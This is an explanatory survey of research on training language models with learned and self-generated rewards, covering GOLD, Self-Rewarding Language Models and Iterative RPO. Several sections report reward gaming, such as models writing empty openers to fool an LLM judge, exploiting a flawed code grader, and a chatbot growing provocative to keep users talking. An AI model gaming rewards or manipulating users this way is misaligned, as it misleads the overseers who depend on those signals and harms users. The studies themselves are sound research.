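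That suits programming contests, where a system needs only one correct solution and doesn't have to be able to reproduce every solution people have submitted. DeepMind's *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) lists GOLD among the changes that raised the share of problems solved. AlphaCode used GOLD-δ with softened weights, replacing *π* with its square root and setting a minimum of 0.05. According to Pang's dissertation, adding GOLD to a one-billion-parameter model raised the solve rate from 10.6% to 12.4% when the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten.

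The technology news site The Decoder reported in *AlphaCode 2 is the hidden champion of Google's Gemini project* that AlphaCode outperformed almost 46% of human competitors and that its successor, AlphaCode 2, outperformed 85%. The dissertation puts AlphaCode 2 at around the 87th percentile. AlphaCode 2 also used GOLD, but it was built on Google's newer Gemini models, so its ranking is poor evidence of how much GOLD contributed.

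### How a learned reward comes to favour bad text

GOLD's rewards apply only to texts that people wrote. In RLHF, the reward model must score whatever the language model produces, including kinds of text absent from the reward model's training data. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, studied how this scoring fails. They call the problem reward gaming because "reward hacking" can also cover tampering with the reward itself.

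One of the three causes they identify is mislabeled training data. To test this under controlled conditions, they turned Sudoku into a writing task, in which a model is given the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid and has to write the rest. They trained a reward model on a million grids, half labeled valid and half invalid. Of the grids labeled valid, 500 were actually invalid, and these were the only grids in the data that ended in 7. The reward model was 99.3% accurate on held-out grids from the same data, but when they gave it 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7, it accepted all of them.

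They then trained a generator on this reward, and soon about 85% of its grids ended in 7. The average reward passed 0.8, which should have meant that about 80% of the grids were valid, but the actual share never reached 15%. Mislabeling 0.05% of the data was enough to make the reinforcement learning fail. A generator trained by MLE on the same positive examples, including the mislabeled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

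Correct labels can also mislead a reward model, because harmless features sometimes coincide with quality. For Chinese–English translation, the team trained a reward model on experts' word-by-word annotations of translation errors. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of error. The translation model learned to insert them, and eventually more than three quarters of its translations contained one. Its BLEU score never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before reinforcement learning. Another run revealed a bias in the reward model towards the word "conduct", which would have been hard to anticipate. The translation model wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence".

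The remaining cause is that training leads the generator to texts unlike any in the reward model's training data. The team trained a summarizer to write a summary that was faithful to every article in a group, using a faithfulness classifier as the reward. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, but more than 90% of the summarizer's outputs ended up with two or fewer, too short to be useful or to contain much that could be unfaithful.

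The Sudoku experiments show how bad reward gaming can get but are weak evidence of how common it is. The team planted the flaws, used very small models, and chose the training settings that gave the highest reward, which makes gaming more likely. The translation and summarization experiments used real annotations and are more persuasive. Pang and colleagues say they wanted to show that reward gaming exists in text generation, and they left open how easily it arises.

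A lower reward doesn't always mean worse text, either. For a chapter of the dissertation, Pang trained translation models in three ways to imitate a slow procedure that generates several translations and picks the best. None of the models matched the procedure's reward, but their translations scored about as well on standard quality measures, and the models took a tenth to a hundredth of the time.

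### Remedies and their limits

The most common remedy is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the generator's probabilities move away from those of the MLE model. This keeps the generator near texts that the reward model can score properly. It also makes the MLE model's weaknesses harder to correct, which is a problem when good reference texts are scarce and the generator may need to move far from that model to improve. Developers also need a measure other than the reward to choose the penalty's strength. In a German–English translation experiment, Pang and colleagues found that translations of long sentences grew more repetitive as the reward rose, even under a strong penalty.

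Developers can also repair the reward by collecting new human judgments of the model's latest outputs and retraining the reward model on them. Pang and colleagues thought this had worked well so far, but it requires money for repeated rounds of annotation and doesn't remove biases that the annotators share. They suggest adding written principles in such cases. Developers can also train the model only on demonstrations, as GOLD does, which gives it less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. Kenton and colleagues' debate training is a later attempt at the same problem.

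Much larger models have not eliminated reward gaming. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a model trained with rewards from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model that had a reference solution to each problem. The trained model stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Thought process:", which the judge consistently rewarded. This closely resembles the two-token summaries, although the judge was hundreds of times larger than the 2022 classifier. Fine-tuning judges on examples of these empty openers made them much harder to fool this way.

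*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) directly tests the KL penalty. The researchers trained a model on programming tasks with a flawed grader, which accepted any solution whose own testing function ran without an error. Without the penalty, the model exploited the flaw in 49.8% of its answers when given the training system prompt. A stronger penalty suppressed the exploit, but it also kept accuracy within three points of the untrained model's, so most of the benefit of training was lost. Pang and colleagues had warned of this trade-off. The researchers' alternative, PPR, reduced the exploit and kept the accuracy gains, at least for this flaw.

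### Users' reactions as a reward

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) looked for a free source of rewards in the behaviour of chatbot users. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, they used conversations between the public and BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot, with 3.1 million messages from the bot and as many from users. They labelled each bot message as good or bad by what the user did next. The signals were whether the user replied, whether the reply had at least 5 or at least 20 words, and whether a reply of at least 5 words had a positive tone or expressed joy. One variant of the tone signal also accepted neutral replies.

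For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation so far and the bot's message. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked the one with the highest score. They did not retrain BlenderBot. The classifiers were right only 60% to 76% of the time on a balanced test set, where guessing would give 50%.

Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and GPT-3.5 checked the replies for bad behaviour. The net win rate is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

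| Signal | Net win rate | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 5+ words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Reply of 20+ words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive tone, 5+ words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joy, 5+ words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Only the results for replies of 20 or more words and for joy were significant at the 5% level. Even these may be slightly inflated, because the team collected a second batch of 100 comparisons mainly for signals that had done well in the first. Some of the gain also comes simply from having 20 candidates to choose from. Picking the reply to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability gave a net win rate of +3.0, though this was not significant.

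Choosing messages that keep people talking made the bot more provocative. Pang and colleagues suggest that it was antagonizing users into answering. The rise in controversial messages from 17.0% to 24.5% and the fall to 8.5% are fairly large for samples of 200, but the rise in unfriendly messages from 9.0% to 12.5% is a difference of only seven messages. Raters most liked the bot that used replies of 20 or more words as its signal, but that signal was also one of the two with the most unfriendly messages. The raters had been asked to look for friendliness, so a bot can evidently get a good average rating despite a minority of bad replies.

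Selecting among 20 candidates limits how far a chatbot can exploit a flawed signal, since BlenderBot had to generate a message before it could be selected. Pang and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning on the same signals might need protection against reward gaming. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a model to earn "Love" reactions from users. Messages that received them were often affectionate goodbyes, so the model began to write "bye, sending love!" When the researchers gave the signal a heavy weight, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes repeated the word over and over. With a moderate weight, the share rose to 2.0% without the repetition.

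## Self-Rewarding Language Models and Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

A language model can also supply the reward when prompted to score an answer or pick the better of two, a technique called LLM-as-a-Judge. At Meta in 2024, Pang worked on two methods that repeatedly train a model on its own answers. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, the model also judges those answers, while Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization checks them against an answer key. Both train the model on preference pairs using DPO.

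### The DPO loss

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. For a prompt *x* with a chosen answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, the loss is

−log σ( *β* log [*π*(*y*⁺ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − *β* log [*π*(*y*⁻ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)] )

Here *π* is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and *π*₀ is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before this round of training. Each ratio measures how much more or less likely training has made an answer. The sigmoid function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With a larger *β*, smaller changes in the ratios bring the loss close to zero, while the model is still near the reference.

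Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. The loss falls as the chosen answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's. But *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) explains that losses of this kind do not guarantee that the chosen answer becomes more likely. The loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's ratio falls further.

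### How the model rewards itself

In RLHF, the reward model usually stays fixed while the language model trains on it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) wanted a reward model that would improve along with the language model. They began with Llama 2 70B, an open model Meta released in 2023, and two sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written by people.

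The first set had 3,200 prompts with highly ranked human answers. The second had 1,630 examples of judging, built from prompts with several answers that people had ranked. The rankings came without explanations, so a model fine-tuned on the first set wrote a justification and a score for each answer. The team kept these when the scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on both sets produced the first model, M1.

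To make training data for the next model, the team had Llama 2-Chat 70B, a separate model that stayed fixed, write new prompts based on eight examples. M1 then wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them out of five. The scoring instructions awarded one point each for relevance, covering a substantial part of the question, usefulness, clear organisation and expert quality. M1 had to justify each score briefly before giving it. Scores varied between runs, so the team averaged three scores from M1 for each answer.

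Suppose a prompt asks for the outline of a story like Orrin's. One answer receives scores of 4, 5 and 4, which average 4.33, and the other three answers average 4.00, 3.33 and 2.67. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, the lowest becomes the rejected one, and the middle two go unused. If the highest and lowest scores are equal, the team discards the prompt. DPO on 3,964 such pairs turned M1 into M2, which then generated and scored 6,942 pairs to train M3. The team also tried training on high-scoring answers alone, but this did not help.

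The self-rewarding procedure depended on other models more than its name suggests. Llama 2-Chat, which had learned from over a million human annotations, wrote the prompts, though the team found that the model in training could write them too. During each round, Anthropic's Claude 2 compared saved versions of the model in training, and these comparisons determined when training stopped.

### How much the self-rewarding added

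AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. Yuan and colleagues also measured how often the model ranked two answers in the same order as people had.

| Model | Win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on human answers only | – | 65.1% | – |
| M1, with judging examples added | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 characters |
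| M2, after one round of self-reward | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 characters |
| M3, after two rounds | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 characters |

M3 had a higher win rate than Claude 2 (17.19%) and a June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%), both strong models at the time. When M3 and M2 answered the same 256 test prompts, GPT-4 chose M3's answer in 47.7% of cases and M2's in 12.5%.

The model's judging improved much less from self-training. Its agreement with people rose by 16.6 points, but 13.6 of those came from the seed examples, which relied on human rankings, and only 3.0 came from two rounds of self-reward. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general. But among answers the model gave full marks, the share that people had ranked highest fell from 44.3% to 43.2% in the last round. The wording of the judging prompt mattered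 far more than the extra training. With a different five-point prompt, the baseline's agreement was 26.6% instead of 65.1%.

The win rates are also hard to interpret because the answers more than doubled in length. Judges tend to rate longer answers more highly, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed. They compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and their preferences agreed with GPT-4's. This makes it less likely that a quirk of GPT-4 explains the win rates, but people can favour long answers too.

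Mathematics barely improved. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten, the combined score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 between M1 and M3. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the seed prompts, few of which required reasoning. Self-judging may also work poorly for mathematics, because a model that cannot solve a problem will often struggle to recognise a correct solution.

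Yuan and colleagues count M1, M2 and M3 as three iterations, but M1 came from ordinary fine-tuning, so the experiment contains only two rounds of self-reward. They expected the improvement to level off eventually but did not test when. They also ran no safety evaluation and left open whether the model could game its own reward. Pang had already shown that models can game separately trained reward models.

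### Replacing the judge with an answer key

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) kept the repeated rounds of training but did not use the model as a judge. For each problem in GSM8K's training set, the model wrote 30 solutions, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. A solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the known answer and 0 otherwise. The team added the human-written solution to the correct ones, so that a problem the model always got wrong could still supply a pair. They then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, up to ten pairs per problem, and trained the model on them. The new model attempted the same problems in the next round.

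They added an NLL term to the DPO loss:

−log σ( *β* log [*π*(*y*⁺ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − *β* log [*π*(*y*⁻ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)] ) − *α* log *π*(*y*⁺ | *x*) / |*y*⁺|

Each *y* now includes the reasoning and the final answer, |*y*⁺| is the length of the chosen solution in tokens, and *π*₀ is the model from the previous round. The weight of the NLL term is *α*, which the team set to 1.

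Suppose *β* is 0.1 and a training step lowers the chosen solution's log-probability by 2 and the rejected solution's by 12. The quantity inside σ is 0.1 × (−2 + 12) = 1, so the DPO term improves from 0.693 to 0.313, even though the model is now about seven times less likely to write the correct solution. If that solution has 100 tokens and its log-probability went from −50 to −52, the NLL term rises from 0.50 to 0.52.

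The total loss still falls, from 1.193 to 0.833, so the NLL term does not rule out such a step. But the total would have fallen further, to 0.813, if the chosen solution had stayed at −50 and the rejected one had fallen by 10. The DPO term is 0.313 in both cases, so plain DPO would give both the same loss.

The team started from Llama 2 70B Chat and also tested the method on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

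| Model | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Plain DPO, one round | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| With NLL term, round 1 | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% | 86.7% | 20.8% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% | – | – |

On GSM8K, plain DPO scored 11.3 points lower than the first round, although it used the same pairs. The log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during plain DPO and rose when the loss included the NLL term, as in the example. Fine-tuning the model on correct solutions before plain DPO did not fix this and gave an accuracy of 60.3%. Fine-tuning on correct solutions without DPO gave only 65.2%, because it also made incorrect solutions more likely. GSM8K training seems to need both to make wrong solutions less likely and to keep right ones likely. On ARC-Challenge, the NLL term added only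 two points.

The gains on GSM8K shrank from 17.5 points in the first round to 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 in the next three. One likely reason is that every round used the same problems, so the model made fewer mistakes to learn from as it improved. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third. Repeating the process still helped more than collecting extra data at the start. One round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8% on GSM8K, while two ordinary rounds reached 78.0%.

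This is self-training, since the model writes nearly all the solutions it learns from, but the reward comes from an outside check. The model cannot raise its reward by rating an answer more highly, as a self-rewarding model can. A self-rewarding model that overrates long answers will train itself to write them, and the next model may well share that bias when it scores them.

The method needs problems with known answers, which excludes much of what people ask chatbots to do. The reward also depends only on the final answer, not the reasoning, so a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question earns the full reward. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge still rose, but the same kind of reward reinforced false statements in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments.

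### The loss in Llama 3 and ESM3

Other developers adopted the loss more readily than the whole procedure. For Llama 3, Meta added an NLL term with a weight of 0.2 to DPO to keep the chosen answers from becoming less likely and to preserve their formatting. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) credits Pang and colleagues for the term. Meta was training on human preferences at this stage, so it adopted the NLL term but not the answer key. The developers of *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter judge model, used the same combined loss with *α* set to 1.

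The loss has also been useful outside language. ESM3 is a generative model that works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins, according to Biohub's *ESM3* page. According to the supplement to the ESM3 paper, the model's developers generated 16 proteins for each of 30,000 prompts. They counted a protein as good if ESM3 predicted its structure with high confidence and that structure came within 1.5 ångströms of the requested shape. They then paired good proteins with clearly worse ones and trained on the combined loss, with *β* at 0.05 and *α* at 0.8.

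ESM3's developers used structure predictions, not laboratory tests, to decide which proteins were good, so the model could in principle have learned to exploit errors in those predictions. They reduced that risk by evaluating the results with a different predictor, ESMFold. When fine-tuned on good proteins alone, the largest model solved 44.6% of a set of difficult design tasks, much less than when trained on pairs. ESM3's best-known product, a new fluorescent protein called esmGFP, came from the base model without this training.

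### Training a judge without human preferences

Pang also co-authored *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), by Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, which trains only the judge. The team constructed its training pairs so that the better answer was known in advance. A model writes a normal answer to an instruction such as "explain how to remove rust from a bicycle chain". It then invents a similar instruction, perhaps about preventing rust, and answers that one well. The second answer is well written but responds poorly to the original instruction, so it becomes the rejected answer.

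The judge writes up to 15 assessments of each pair, and the team keeps one in which the judge picks the intended winner. The team fine-tunes Llama 3 70B Instruct on these assessments, uses the improved judge to write the next set, and starts the next round of fine-tuning from the original model. Checking against the intended winner is more reliable than trusting the judge's own opinion, but less reliable than using an answer key, because the answer meant to be worse may sometimes be fine.

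On RewardBench, a test for judges and reward models, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 88.3% over five rounds. Mixtral, a different open model, had written the initial assessments, and the first round accounted for 8.5 of the 12.9 points. Agreement with human judgments on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%, while accuracy on HelpSteer2, another set of human preferences, rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. The RewardBench result alone would therefore overstate how much the judge's agreement with people improved. Later work from the same Meta group continued to rely on checkable judgments. J1 (2025) trained judges by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, according to the personal website of Ping Yu, a co-author of both papers.

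### Whether self-rewarding keeps improving a model

Later tests suggest that self-rewarding runs out of useful pairs of answers to train on. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran the method for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers. The gap between the scores shrank ninefold. As the model improved, its worst answers came to resemble its best, and DPO provides little training signal when the two answers are nearly the same.

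Their remedy uses the original model's answers as the rejected ones when they score lower, and answers from a temporary model trained one step ahead as the chosen ones when they score higher. With about the same amount of computation, it reached a 29.44% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding. The model still scores the answers, however, so the remedy doesn't correct bias in its scoring.

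There is more direct evidence that the judgments are unreliable. A model trained with DPO contains a second, implicit judge, because *β* log (*π*/*π*₀) can score any answer. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared this score with the written judgments of a self-rewarding Mistral 7B in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The two judges disagreed on about half of the pairs in every round, as often as they would by chance. On new pairs, disagreement rose slightly, from 49.5% to 52.5%. These results don't show which judge was wrong, and Llama 2 70B may have been more consistent. Zhou and colleagues improved results by training the two judges to agree and using only pairs on which they did, though two judges inside one model can also make the same mistake.

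Mathematics remained a weak point in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested self-rewarding on mathematics with stronger models. Qwen2.5-Math-72B averaged 57.1% over six tests after the initial fine-tuning, then 58.7%, 58.5% and 55.8% after successive rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. When the model instead compared candidate steps as it worked through a problem, its average rose from 55.9% to 60.6%.

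Two of the six tests are small contests, with 30 and 40 questions, but they count as much as the large ones. Three extra wrong answers on them account for the whole decline under ordinary self-rewarding, and eight extra right answers account for most of the gain from judging steps. The evidence that ordinary self-rewarding stalls in mathematics is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does harm. The step-by-step version also had outside help, since OpenAI's o1 wrote the example judgments used to train the model to assess steps.

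Self-rewarding can also amplify a model's existing bias. Language models tend to prefer their own writing, and the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that self-rewarding loops strengthen this preference. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), adds that the optimisation in self-training can itself make a model worse, even without a faulty reward.

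Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, reach a more optimistic conclusion in theory. They prove that, under certain assumptions, error falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of samples, and that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. But their reward is the log-probability the model gives its own answer, not a written judgment, so the proof does not cover Yuan and colleagues' method.

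The proof also concerns a model's confidence more than the correctness of its answers. Fu and colleagues count a model as failing on a prompt when it gives its most likely answer a probability of one half or less. A model would pass if it gave a 90% probability to the answer that Orrin reported a leaking valve because there was one, whether or not that answer was right.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards based on a model's confidence, including log-probability, and on majority votes among its answers. Performance rose at first and later collapsed with every method. Such rewards strengthen whatever the model already favoured, which helps only if its confident answers tend to be right. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) derives a threshold for dataset size from a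 mathematical model of many problems that share a parameter.

He and colleagues deliberately left out general self-rewarding of the kind Yuan and colleagues proposed, so the collapse is only indirect evidence about it. They found steadier improvement when the reward came from self-verification, which takes advantage of tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one.
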